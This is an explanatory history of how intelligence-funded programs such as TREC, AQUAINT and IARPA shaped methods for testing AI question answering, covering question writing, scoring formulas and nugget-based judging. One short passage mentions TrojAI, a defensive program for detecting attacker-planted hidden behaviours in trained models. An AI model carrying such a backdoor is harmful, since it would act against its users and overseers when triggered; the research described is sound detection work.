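# How intelligence community research programs shaped methods for evaluating AI reasoning

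## The programs and the vocabulary of evaluation

Intelligence analysts write assessments for government decision makers, usually from incomplete and conflicting information. Since the start of this century, US intelligence research offices have paid for software and methods to help analysts, and for large tests of whether these worked. Much of the testing was public, and it was often run together with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement standards. Teams from universities and companies entered forecasts of world events, tools for weighing evidence, and programs that answered questions from news archives. The organisers published the scores and much of what they had learned about scoring.

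People who now test large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, face many of the same difficulties. They have to write questions, grade free-text answers, and decide how to score a confident mistake against an admission of ignorance. Their methods resemble those of the intelligence programs, but it is harder to establish how much they borrowed. Several of the best ideas predate these programs, and some are simple enough that people keep reinventing them.

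### TREC and who paid for it

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a public series of tests for systems that search text, and NIST has run it since 1992. According to NIST's *A Brief History of TREC*, Donna Harman and Charles Wayne started it as one of three evaluations within TIPSTER, a text-processing program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and opened it to groups that DARPA did not fund. The first round supplied 2 gigabytes of text and 50 topics, which are written descriptions of what a searcher wants to find. The main difficulty was getting systems to handle that much text. Harman's *The Text Retrieval Conferences* reports that 28 groups took part. Ten years later there were 93 groups from 21 countries, according to NIST's *Proceedings 2002*.

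In 1999 TREC added a question answering track, a separate task within the conference with its own rules and entrants. TREC's search systems had returned lists of documents for a person to read, but systems in the new track had to return a short snippet of text containing the answer. The track used factoid questions, which have a short factual answer such as a name or a date, on any subject. According to NIST's *Overview* of that first year, this was the first large-scale evaluation of question answering not restricted to one domain, and the most accurate systems found a correct answer to more than two thirds of the questions.

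TREC was a public NIST conference series that had defence funding from the start and intelligence funding later. NIST and an office of DARPA co-sponsored the 1999 conference, and NIST's *Proceedings 1999* lists no intelligence office among the sponsors. By 2002 the sponsors were NIST, DARPA and the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office that served the intelligence agencies. Some accounts describe ARDA as a defence body and others as an intelligence one. Both are correct, because ARDA belonged to the National Security Agency, which is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department.

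TREC's design was older than any of these sponsors' involvement. In the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues compared ways of indexing documents, and Harman, in *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)*, credited them with showing how important it was to build test collections and compare systems on them. A test collection is a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and a record of which documents answer which query. Harman also wrote that TREC was inspired by the success of the Message Understanding Conferences, a defence-backed series from the late 1980s in which software extracted facts from military messages and news stories.

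### How a shared test works

In a shared test, every team gets the same task and data and is scored the same way. NIST's *About TREC* describes the steps. NIST sends all the teams the same documents and questions. Each team runs its own system on them and returns the results, ranked from best to worst. NIST then merges the top results from all the teams into a pool, and assessors, the people who write test questions or judge systems' answers, decide which items in the pool are correct. NIST computes the scores, and the cycle ends with a workshop. The test collections and scoring software remain available afterwards to anyone who wants to test a system. Pooling reduces the number of documents assessors must judge, since nobody could check a million documents against every question, but documents that no team retrieved are never judged.

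For the question answering track the rules needed an extra step, because a system returned pieces of text where a search engine would have returned documents. NIST's *Question Answering Collections* sets out the format of the first three years. A system could offer up to five answers to each question, in order of preference, each with the number of a document that supported it. A correct answer in first place earned 1, in second place 1/2, and so on down to 1/5; if none of the five was correct the question earned 0. The system's overall score was the average, which goes by the name of mean reciprocal rank:

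MRR = (1/N) × Σ (1/rᵢ)

Here N is the number of questions and rᵢ is the rank of the first correct answer to question i. If the system returns no correct answer to a question, that question adds zero to the sum. With three questions, a system whose first correct answer is ranked first on one, third on another, and missing on the last scores (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.44.

This formula gives zero both to a system that offers no answers and to one that offers five wrong answers. That doesn't suit many users. Burger, Cardie and colleagues (2003) wrote in their research plan for the field, *Issues, Tasks and Program Structures to Roadmap Research in Question & Answering*, that incorrect answers are worse than no answers. So a common score can rank twenty systems fairly and still reward something that the eventual user doesn't want.

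A held-out test uses questions and answers that a system's builders have not seen. TREC met that condition by issuing new questions for each round. A baseline is the simpler method, or the untreated group of people, against which evaluators compare a system. In the 1999 track, fairly simple methods that treated a text as an unordered bag of words were good enough when an answer could run to 250 bytes, about a paragraph. At 50 bytes, systems needed more sophisticated language processing. Without the simple methods as a baseline, evaluators could have mistaken the elaborate systems' results on the longer answers for evidence of language understanding.

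NIST, which organises TREC, credits it with making retrieval systems about twice as effective in its first six years, and says most commercial search engines adopted technology that teams first developed there. Some of the improvement would surely have come without TREC. But the common scoring let groups with quite different techniques see which worked better on the same material, as Harman was already reporting after the second conference.

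People who had competed gave a less flattering account. *Towards the Open Advancement of Question Answering Systems* (Ferrucci, Nyberg and colleagues, 2009) reports the conclusions of a February 2008 meeting of question answering researchers from industry and universities. Mature systems tuned to TREC's factoid questions got the first answer right about 70% of the time, but their performance tended to drop dramatically on new subjects or types of question. Ferrucci and colleagues suspected that teams were over-tuning their systems to each year's test, so that progress was "incremental rather than general". They also complained that published papers gave too little detail for anyone to replicate a result or tell which component had produced it. They proposed sharing code and testing on several different problems at once.

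The over-tuning charge is plausible, but the drop alone doesn't prove it, because a new task may be harder than the old one. Ferrucci and colleagues were also writing to encourage new sponsored research programs, so they had a reason to dwell on what existing programs had missed. Their main point holds despite both objections. A team that can't memorise answers because the questions are hidden can still spend a year on the one kind of question it knows is coming.

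### ARDA, AQUAINT and IARPA

ARDA's main effort in this area was AQUAINT (Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence), which ran from 2001 to 2008. NIST's *Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence* (2003) describes the program's aim as finding relevant and timely information in massive amounts of data across languages and formats, and giving people such as intelligence analysts focused answers to complex questions. Analysts were meant to ask a series of connected questions and steer the search together with the machine. The technology also had to handle opinion, deception, and missing or contradictory information, and a factoid test measures little of this.

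The 2003 research plan shows the distance between the two. Burger and colleagues ranked questioners in four levels: the casual questioner, the template questioner, the cub reporter and the professional information analyst. A casual questioner needs a simple fact from a single document. For an analyst, the system has to search many sources, reconcile conflicting data, offer alternatives and draw conclusions. Their example was Elián González, the Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute in 2000. A casual questioner asks why he left the United States. An analyst asks how the Cuban community there reacted to the decision about him, which covers every relevant statement and action by a large number of people, including planned ones. The committee's ultimate goal was the analyst level, where question answering starts to deserve the name of reasoning and answers become difficult to mark right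 or wrong.

AQUAINT and TREC were closely linked. Ellen Voorhees of NIST, who coordinated TREC's question answering track, and Steve Maiorano, who gave a CIA e-mail address, both helped write the plan. In 2005 the track drew its answers from a collection of news text that carried AQUAINT's name. The program's own description lists "sponsoring" TREC among its achievements. That is fair as a statement about funding during the program's years, but it can't apply to the origin of TREC or the track, since TREC was nine years old and the track two when AQUAINT began. Ferrucci and colleagues listed the two separately, with AQUAINT among funded research programs and TREC among open evaluations.

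ARDA also started Novel Intelligence from Massive Data (NIMD) in 2002. NIMD funded tools to help analysts form and test hypotheses and guard against surprise, so its evaluators had to study people at work as well as software.

ARDA was later renamed the Disruptive Technology Office. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, merged it with research units from the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to form the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). AQUAINT therefore began under ARDA and finished after IARPA had absorbed it. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, recounts the merger in *Igniting a Technical Renaissance*. Steven Nixon, then ODNI's director of science and technology, told AFCEA that research inside an operational agency always loses out to immediate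 needs.

IARPA copied DARPA's way of working. Program managers set a goal, and companies, universities and national laboratories do the research, rather than a single in-house laboratory. In 2013 its programs typically lasted three to five years and had "clearly defined and measurable end goals", according to IARPA's *Organization*. Funding research on those terms requires a way of measuring success before the work starts, which helps to explain why so many IARPA programs left behind evaluation methods. One division's aims bore directly on reasoning. IARPA's *Incisive Analysis*, also from 2013, lists among the common features of that division's programs giving the analyst the reasoning behind a result and dealing explicitly with uncertainty and the origin of data.

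Six IARPA programs matter most for AI evaluation methods. Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), which IARPA announced in 2010, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 to find better ways of combining many people's judgements. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition began in 2017 and paired human forecasters with statistical models.

At about the same time, CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) tested whether structured methods and online collaboration improve reasoned reports. In 2023, IARPA sought proposals for REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), a program to develop software that comments on an analyst's draft, pointing out missing evidence and weak arguments.

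The other two programs concern faults in AI systems. TrojAI, which began in 2019, researches ways to detect hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a trained model. NIST runs the program's tests. BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations), which IARPA introduced in 2023, studies the vulnerabilities of large language models.

In late 2026 IARPA is still part of ODNI, but it is changing. Russell Miller has been director since December 2025. According to IARPA's *Leadership*, he is leading the office through a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0". The emphasis is on fast delivery. In April IARPA (2026) released five AI-focused programs for extracting information from sources such as satellite imagery, circuit designs and online video, under what it calls an accelerator framework. In July IARPA (2026) opened a marketplace where intelligence agencies can find products that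 companies have already built. Offering existing products is quite different from the mission in IARPA's *Our Mission*, which is to do high-risk research that others then put to use.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that ODNI, IARPA's parent agency, had lost about 200 people since the start of June and had little more than half its January 2025 staff. By November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, was asking some of them to come back, according to an NBC News report in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). These figures cover ODNI as a whole and don't show how many people IARPA lost.

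Some in Congress want IARPA to study AI risk more directly. The bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require IARPA to research how the intelligence agencies' use of AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation, and what could go wrong when their AI systems interact with an adversary's. It would also have the National Security Agency provide a test-bed where outside researchers could examine AI models before release. The committee reported the bill in August 2026, but that step does not make it law.

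### Capability evaluation and safety evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. A safety evaluation tests whether a system could cause or enable serious harm, or whether it behaves as its developers intend. The TREC question answering track was a capability evaluation, as are modern benchmarks of mathematics or programming problems. TrojAI's search for planted behaviours is a safety evaluation.

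One experiment can evaluate both capability and safety. If evaluators measure how well a model finds flaws in software, they learn something about its usefulness to a programmer and about the damage an attacker could do with it. Safety evaluators have more need to rule out a score that is too low because the testers set the system up badly. Such a score is a disappointment in a capability evaluation, but in a safety evaluation it can lead a developer to release something dangerous.

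Most of the intelligence programs evaluated the capabilities of a machine or of a person working with one. Only TrojAI and BENGAL were about the safety of AI systems from the outset. AQUAINT and ACE developed their techniques for other purposes, and those techniques may need to meet a stricter standard when used to evaluate safety.

### Evidence of influence, and lost lessons

Two evaluations may look alike for several reasons, so a claim that one shaped the other needs evidence of a connection. Documented inheritance means a later evaluation cites an earlier one, reuses its data or other materials, or has some of the same people running it. Resemblance means the two share a design, without evidence that one came from the other.

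The kinds of evidence differ in strength:

- A citation is strongest when an author names the earlier work as the source of a particular choice, as Harman did in tracing TREC to the Message Understanding Conferences. A mention in a long survey of related work shows only that the authors had heard of it.
- Shared people make a connection likely without showing what they carried across. John Prager of IBM and Tomek Strzalkowski of the State University of New York at Albany, for instance, signed both the 2003 research plan and the 2008 critique.
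- Shared data are easy to verify, but a team can reuse a collection of documents and score its systems in an entirely new way.
- Resemblance is the weakest, because both designs may descend from a common ancestor.

A present-day benchmark with hidden questions and a public ranking closely resembles TREC, but it also resembles the speech recognition tests that DARPA ran in the 1980s. The practice of comparing systems on a common collection goes back further, to Cranfield. Without a citation, a dataset or a person connecting them, it is impossible to tell from the resemblance alone which of these the benchmark's designers learned from, if any.

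A lesson counts as lost if somebody published it and evaluators later worked without it. It must have been published because outsiders could not have forgotten a finding in a classified file. The definition concerns what evaluators do, whatever they cite, so a team that keeps its test questions hidden has not lost anything, even if it has never heard of TREC. Evaluators rediscover a lesson when they later work it out for themselves, and the harm from losing it is whatever went wrong in the meantime.

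The warning from Ferrucci and colleagues about over-tuning meets the first condition, since IBM published it in 2009. Whether it meets the second depends on how often later evaluators tested systems on kinds of questions the builders had not prepared for. That can be hard to determine today because AI companies do much of their testing in private, so a practice missing from the published record may still exist inside a company.

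## Choosing who writes the questions

Each kind of question writer tends to cause a different problem. People who can see the answer as they write tend to give it away in their wording. People who actually want to know the answer may ask for information that the test's documents don't contain, or ask so loosely that two assessors would accept different answers. Specialists can write questions that are too hard for everyone else, but then few people can check them. TREC's question answering track tried several kinds of question writer in its first seven years, and NIST documented the problems.

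### From documents to search logs

For the first test, in 1999, people wrote the questions, working largely from documents that contained the answers. In 2000, NIST took 500 questions that real users had typed into search engines, and its assessors reworded some of these to make another 193, for a total of 693. The best system that year, Falcon from Southern Methodist University, answered about 65% of them, and the next best about 42%. The leaders in 1999 had scored slightly higher than Falcon, but the two years' scores were not directly comparable because the questions came from different sources. NIST called Falcon's result a very significant improvement because it judged real users' questions to be considerably harder than made-up ones. That is plausible, but NIST would have needed to run the 1999 systems on the new questions to show how much harder they were.

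Real questions also needed a lot of sorting before they could serve as a test. Voorhees's *Evaluating the Evaluation* describes the 2002 procedure, which drew candidates from the logs of MSNSearch and AskJeeves. Assessors looked for answers in about a million news articles from the late 1990s and 2000. NIST staff then chose 500 questions, mostly ones with answers but also some for which the assessors had found none. In the end, 46 had no known answer. The staff corrected spelling and grammar without changing the content, and excluded requests for definitions, such as who Duke Ellington was.

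The questions were genuine, but they were not a fair sample of what people ask, because the set favoured topics that newspapers covered and questions with short answers. A search log also keeps only the words of a query, so NIST could not find out why the person wanted the answer.

### Writing before or after the search

By 2003 TREC had settled on an imaginary questioner, an adult native speaker of English and average reader of American newspapers who had come across a term and wanted to know more about it. NIST's assessors stood in for this reader. According to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, NIST staff picked people, organisations and things from search logs. An assessor chose one of these targets, such as Franz Kafka or Club Med, and wrote down what he or she would want to know about it. Most of the time, assessors searched the news collection only after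 writing their questions. If they knew nothing about a target, they could look it up on Google before writing.

Because the assessors wrote their questions before reading the documents, they couldn't copy the documents' wording. But many of the questions had no answer in the collection, and others broke the rules of the test, such as list questions whose answers weren't names. NIST staff had to edit the questions heavily, which took longer than they had expected, and they built a few sets directly from the documents to reach the number they needed. Voorhees conceded that the finished questions were no longer true samples of the assessors' interests.

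In 2005 NIST reversed the order and had assessors search the collection before writing their questions. Voorhees and Dang explain in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* that many of the previous year's question sets had been unusable because the collection held too little about the target. Assessors tried to phrase each question as they would have if they had never seen the documents. When a fact could only produce a question too obviously written from its answer, they saved it for a final catch-all request for other interesting information.

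The new order produced more answerable questions. The share of factoid questions with no answer in the collection fell from about 10% (22 of 230) in 2004 to about 5% (17 of 362) in 2005. It is harder to tell whether the wording of the questions also gave systems more clues. The best system's accuracy on factoid questions fell from 77% to 71%, when such clues should have raised it. But NIST had also introduced events as targets and written more questions that depended on earlier answers, and both changes made the test harder.

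The format also distorted the questions. Every set had to include a list question whose answers were names, so assessors sometimes asked for lists they had no interest in.

### Four military analysts and 25 topics

In the same year TREC ran a smaller test, the relationship task, which repeated a 2004 pilot within AQUAINT. Burger and colleagues had planned for systems to face something like analysts' questions by 2005, and the task met that schedule. Four military analysts, the kind of people the research was meant to serve, wrote 25 topics, each describing a situation and then asking for evidence about a connection.

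For the analysts in AQUAINT, two entities had a relationship if one could influence the other, and their definition covered both how it could do this and why it would want to. They listed eight spheres in which to look for relationships: money, movement of goods, family ties, communication pathways, organisational ties, being in the same place, common interests, and timing. They also cared about missing evidence, because an analyst who found no support for a suspected tie needed to know whether the tie did not exist or somebody was hiding it.

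The published sample concerns arms trafficking to Colombian insurgents. The analyst wants to know the routes by which weapons enter the country and who is involved. From the systems' responses, an assessor drew up a list of nuggets, which are single pieces of information that a response either contains or lacks, and marked each as vital or merely acceptable:

| Evidence | Assessor's mark |
|---|---|
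| Aircraft carry weapons from Jordan to Peru and drop them over southern Colombia | Vital |
| Jordan denies involvement in the smuggling | Acceptable |
| Jordan contends that a Peruvian general bought the rifles and had them shipped along the Amazon | Vital |
| Peru says there is no such general | Acceptable |
| The FARC guerrillas receive arms from various points, including Ecuador and both coasts | Vital |
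| Arms cross several borders, not only Peru's | Acceptable |

Only nuggets marked vital counted towards the main part of the score, so a system could leave out both denials and lose nothing on that part. Yet for someone worried about concealment, Peru's statement that the general doesn't exist is among the most useful items in the table, since either Jordan or Peru must be wrong. The five assessors who judged the responses had not written the topics, whereas in TREC's main task the assessors who wrote the questions also judged the answers. One sample can't show that the assessors undervalued useful items throughout, but it illustrates the risk of using an expert's question without having the expert judge the answers.

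Entrants could let people help their systems if they described the help. The best run with manual help, from CL Research, scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best fully automatic run, from MIT, scored 0.228. Six groups submitted ten runs, compared with 30 groups and 71 runs in the main task.

The gap between 0.276 and 0.228 is not a reliable measure of what a human helper adds. MIT's automatic run beat the other five runs that had manual help. Voorhees had also calculated that in the 2003 test of definition questions, which NIST scored in much the same way, two systems had to differ by about 0.1 over 50 questions for 95% confidence that one was better. The relationship task had half as many questions and a gap about half that size. The low scores across all the runs are better evidence, and they suggest that neither kind of system was close to satisfying an analyst.

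Military authors wrote questions for TREC for only one year. According to Dang, Lin and Kelly, in *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*, NIST's own assessors wrote the 30 topics for the 2006 version. They filled in five fixed templates, such as one asking for evidence that some kind of goods had moved from one place to another, and added a short narrative. The sample narrative was still worded as an analyst's request, beginning "The analyst would like to know".

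The templates made the questions more uniform and may also have made them easier to answer with crude methods. The University of Maryland prepared a baseline that put the template's words into a search engine and returned every sentence sharing at least one significant word with the question. Only two of the entrants' initial runs scored higher, and one of those had human help. The 2005 topics had no such baseline, so it is impossible to say whether questions in the analysts' own wording would have been any harder to answer this way.

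### The wording problem at scale

TREC produced hundreds of questions a year. By the mid-2010s, researchers were training neural networks that needed tens of thousands, and paid crowdworkers were the obvious people to write them. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. They showed each worker one paragraph at a time and asked them to spend about four minutes writing up to five questions and highlighting the answers in the text. Because every answer was a stretch of the paragraph, a computer could mark the results.

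To keep workers from reusing the paragraph's words in their questions, Rajpurkar and colleagues told them to avoid those words, repeated the reminder above every paragraph, and disabled copying and pasting. NIST had asked much the same of its assessors in 2005. These measures only partly solved the problem. One SQuAD question is "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?", and the matching sentence is "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." A program can find the answer by aligning the two sentences and picking the word in the same position as "who."

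The 2021 paper *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* measured this kind of echo with a simple ratio:

overlap = |Q ∩ C| / |Q|

Q stands for the words in the question and C for the words in the passage, so the ratio is the share of the question's words that also occur in the passage. Six of the eight words in the Wittenberg question appear in the matching sentence, which gives 0.75. When the researchers sorted SQuAD's test questions by this ratio, models based on BERT, a widely used language model at the time, did worse on the questions with low overlap. Those questions might simply have been harder, but Rajpurkar and colleagues had a result that counts against this explanation, at least for grammar. Their own model did worse as the question's structure differed more from the sentence's, but people did not.

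Google took the questions for its Natural Questions dataset from its search logs. Announcing the dataset, Kwiatkowski and Collins (2019) said that there was no large public source of questions from people who were actually seeking information. TREC had been publishing such questions for almost two decades, but its collection was much smaller. Rajpurkar and colleagues put it at 1,479 questions, while Natural Questions had over 300,000 training examples. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues explain that an annotator saw each anonymised query beside a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, and marked a paragraph and a short answer, or recorded that the page had neither. People wrote their queries before the search returned the page, so they could not have copied from it.

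Having different people write and answer the questions introduces its own bias. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) points out that annotators need a search tool to find answers to other people's questions, which skews the test towards whatever the tool turns up. The paper describes this bias as moderate, and arguably less of a problem than the hints writers give when they know the answer. It also says that collecting a truly unbiased set is probably impractical.

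A third approach resembled what NIST's assessors had done in 2004. For *TyDi QA* (2020), a test in a range of very different languages, writers asked about subjects that interested them but that they didn't know well, without seeing the answers. Some of their questions were vague in a way that exam questions seldom are. Someone who asks what sugar is made from, for example, might want a chemical formula or the name of a plant. According to the paper, systems had by then mostly solved the datasets whose writers had seen the answers, such as SQuAD, while those whose writers hadn't, such as Natural Questions, remained largely unsolved. The datasets also differed in other ways, including how much text a system had to read, so the comparison supports the point about wording but doesn't prove it.

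This lesson was never really lost. NIST described the problem in print in 2005, and SQuAD took precautions against it in 2016. SQuAD accepted what remained of the problem in order to have a hundred thousand questions that a computer could mark.

### Questions from specialists

As language models improved, crowdworkers could no longer write hard enough questions, and test builders turned to people with advanced training. For *GPQA*, Rein and colleagues (2023) paid specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write 448 multiple-choice questions. Other specialists in the same field answered each question and suggested corrections. They matched the answer key 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, although they had free use of the web and typically spent over half an hour on a question.

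The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. They collected questions from nearly a thousand contributors and offered cash prizes for the best ones. They first tested each submission on several leading AI models, and passed it to human reviewers only if the models failed. The models available at release scored under 10% on the exam.

That filter is a sensible way to get hard questions, but it also selects questions whose official answers are wrong, because models fail those too. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse audited the chemistry and biology questions that had no images and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 and gave the answer as oganesson, a synthetic element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, and which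 may be neither a gas nor chemically inert. The organisers' own later review of a similar group of subjects found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Both figures are high enough to matter when developers compare models near the top of the scale, because a model could get a perfect score only by giving the wrong answers in the key.

The people best able to write questions about hazardous knowledge have good reason not to publish them. For the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, Li and colleagues (2024) had academics and technical consultants write 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, and removed sensitive material before release. The test is called a proxy because it measures knowledge close to the dangerous kind. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is more practical, with 322 questions from dozens of virologists about problems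 that come up in laboratory work. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% in April 2025, and developers have released far stronger models since.

The virologists may have scored 22% because the questions demand know-how that is rare even among specialists, as intended. The score could also be low because the question writers recorded personal habits and preferences that equally competent colleagues don't share. Careful review by other virologists makes the second explanation less likely, but can't rule it out when the only people qualified to check the answer key are specialists like those who disagreed with it.

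A cheaper alternative is to take questions from what specialists have already published. *ResearchQA* (2025) covers 75 academic fields by extracting questions, and the criteria for marking the answers, from survey articles. As in the TREC method of 1999, the document comes before the question. However, an AI system that searches the web may find the survey from which a question came. The researchers blocked the source articles from search results for the systems over which they had enough control, but they could not do this for every system.

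The only evidence that any of this descends from the questions military analysts wrote in 2005 is resemblance, and both have a much older common ancestor in the university examination, which specialists have always written. Factoid questions do have a documented line from TREC to later tests. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite the TREC track and compare their questions with its own, and *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* uses CuratedTrec, a set made from old TREC data. The analysts' topics had much less chance to influence anyone. NIST's page for the *AQUAINT Relationship Pilot 2004* lists every file as password protected, six groups took part in the public task that followed, and the analysts had left by 2006.

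GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam resemble the relationship task less than they appear to. The analysts' topics were requests for information they lacked. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam used questions from specialists who knew the answers, or believed they did, and wanted to find out whether a machine could answer them. In that respect the two tests are closer to SQuAD, although their question writers were far better qualified.

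### The missing customer

When an analyst asks a question at work, somebody will use the answer to make a decision. Most test questions aren't asked for anyone who needs the answer, and this changes what counts as a good one. Burger and colleagues borrowed an example from Wendy Lehnert, an early theorist of question answering: "Why did John roller-skate to McDonald's last night?" "Because he was hungry" is true, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to know why he didn't walk. Someone who knows that John skates everywhere and eats only health food would instead want to know why he went to McDonald's. The right answer depends on what the questioner already knows, which the wording of the question doesn't reveal.

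Time can also disappear from a question. Until 2005, TREC's assessors would accept "Ronald Reagan" as the president of the United States if the supporting article dated from 1987. Once events became targets, the assessors had to consider the period a question implied, and Voorhees and Dang agreed that they should. From 2006, assessors judged present-tense questions as of the date of the last article in the collection. Still, nobody needed the answers by a particular date.

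The topics that analysts wrote themselves already left out most of the circumstances of an analyst's work. The Colombian sample describes a worried analyst, but it includes no one the analyst reports to, no decision that depends on the answer, and no deadline. A deadline would have made little sense anyway, because systems in 2005 were searching news that ended in 2000. Without a decision or a deadline, a response couldn't earn credit for settling the point that mattered most or for providing a partial answer in time.

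Leaving the customer out made sense because, if the right answer depends on who is asking, assessors need to know a lot about that person before they can mark anything, and two assessors may imagine different people. TREC's average newspaper reader was a compromise, specific enough to guide the assessors but general enough that any of them could judge answers from that reader's point of view.

The 2006 task restored a little of the customer's role. Each team could send the assessor a form asking what he or she wanted, which the assessor had three minutes to fill in. The teams then revised their answers. In the eleven before-and-after comparisons that Dang and colleagues report, seven scores rose, two stayed the same and two fell. Most of the gains were small, and they may have come from other improvements teams made to their systems in the extra weeks. Still, teams could ask what a question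 meant, which a system taking GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam cannot do.

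## Judging answers written in free text

A single right answer can be worded in many acceptable ways, and a program that compares strings will reject most of them. TREC's assessors therefore read the answers themselves. Their rules for short answers were fairly simple, but longer answers needed a separate method, which TREC introduced in 2003 and language models now carry out.

### Four judgments for a short answer

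One TREC question asked which US river is called Big Muddy, and assessors accepted the Mississippi. When systems could return 50 bytes of text, "Mississippi" alone scored no higher than a fragment that included the name among unrelated words. Voorhees used these answers in *Evaluating the Evaluation* to explain why, in 2002, TREC began asking for the exact answer. From then on, assessors chose among four judgments. The sample answers below are illustrations.

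| Judgment | When it applies | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The string contains no right answer | "the Ohio" |
| Unsupported | The answer is right, but the document sent with it doesn't back it up | "the Mississippi", with an article that never mentions the nickname |
| Inexact | The answer is right and supported, but the string has extra words or lacks part of the answer | "Mississippi is the longest river" |
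| Right | The string is exactly the answer, and the document supports it | "the Mississippi", with an article that gives the nickname |

Only the last judgment counted towards a system's accuracy. The document mattered because some systems found answers on the web and then searched TREC's news collection for an article to attach. An answer also had to include units where the question called for them. If several things shared a name, the answer had to be about the famous one. Voorhees and Dang give the example of a question about the Taj Mahal, for which an answer about the Taj Mahal casino was not accepted. Two assessors judged each answer independently, and a third settled any disagreement.

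In 2006 TREC divided correct answers into two categories. An answer supported by its own document was locally correct if a more recent document in the collection contradicted it, and globally correct if none did. Dang and colleagues explain that only globally correct answers now counted. Assessors therefore had to consider the rest of the collection as well as the answer's own document.

List questions, such as one asking for the names of chewing gums, needed two measures. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct and distinct, and recall is the share of all known answers that it found. If a system returns eight names, four of them correct, and assessors know of ten, its precision is 0.5 and its recall 0.4. TREC combined the two into an F score:

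F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives about 0.44. The result is always closer to the lower of the two figures, so a system that finds almost nothing scores low even if what it finds is correct.

### Counting nuggets

Nobody can list the right answers to "Who is Vlad the Impaler?", one of the definition questions that TREC added in 2003. Two good replies may have little in common. NIST's solution was to count nuggets, as it later did for the military analysts' topics. The method has four steps:

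1. The assessor reads the replies from all the systems in one long list. From these, and from searches made while writing the question, the assessor draws up a list of nuggets.
2. The assessor marks some nuggets as vital, meaning that a good reply must include them. The others are okay: interesting enough to be welcome, but unnecessary.
3. The assessor goes through the replies one at a time and marks which nuggets each contains. The match is by meaning, whatever the wording, and a nugget counts once however often the reply repeats it.
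4. NIST computes recall, precision and F from the marks.

Recall is the number of vital nuggets in the reply divided by the number on the list. Precision ought to be the share of the reply's contents that are worth having. But that requires a count of everything in the reply, and assessors in a pilot study had found it impossible to make one, according to Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006). NIST used length as a substitute. Each matched nugget, vital or okay, earned the reply an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces:

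allowance = 100 × nuggets matched

precision = 1 if length ≤ allowance, otherwise 1 − (length − allowance) / length

The F score for nuggets has a weight, β, which NIST set at 3 to make recall three times as important as precision:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall) = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

Suppose the list has 3 vital nuggets, and a reply of 500 characters contains 2 of them and 1 okay nugget. Recall is 2/3, or 0.67. The reply exceeds its 300-character allowance by 200, so precision is 1 − 200/500, or 0.60. F is about 0.66.

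If the system doubles its reply to 1,000 characters and includes the missing vital nugget, precision drops to 0.40 but F rises to 0.87. If it instead keeps the reply at 500 characters and loses the okay nugget, F drops only to about 0.63. The formula penalizes extra length only lightly when the added text contains a vital nugget, and it penalizes a false statement only for the characters it takes up.

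### Zeros, and a pyramid of votes

In 2005, the University of Maryland tried the method on a person by having him answer that year's 75 catch-all requests for other interesting information. He wrote down what he thought were good nuggets, and NIST's assessors marked his work along with the systems'. He scored 0.299 out of 1, and the best system, from the National Security Agency, scored 0.248. The difference is well within the error Voorhees had estimated for such tests.

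Voorhees and Dang suggested that people may simply differ over what is interesting. They also warned against treating 0.299 as an upper limit for machines. The man had sometimes repeated information from earlier questions, which the rules excluded. He also wrote more briefly than the best systems, which helped his precision (0.482) and hurt his recall (0.296). He named less than a third of what the assessor considered vital, and this low recall explains nearly all of the result. With β at 3, perfect precision at the same recall would still have produced only about 0.32.

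Many questions also had a median score of zero, meaning at least half the runs earned nothing. Only vital nuggets count towards recall, so a reply with only okay nuggets gets zero, the same as an empty one. The risk was greatest when the list had few vital nuggets. Lin and Demner-Fushman found that 13 of 50 questions had only one or two in 2003, as did 17 of 64 in 2004 and 21 of 75 in 2005. When a question has a single vital nugget, one doubtful decision by an assessor can move a system's recall from 0 to 1.

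Their remedy, the nugget pyramid, has several assessors judge whether each nugget is vital. A nugget's weight depends on how many assessors consider it vital, and recall is the total weight of the nuggets in the reply divided by the total weight of all the nuggets on the list. For example, if 9, 4 and 1 assessors consider three nuggets vital, a reply that contains only the second has a recall of 4/14, or about 0.29. Under the old method, its recall would be 0 if the original assessor had marked only the first nugget as vital.

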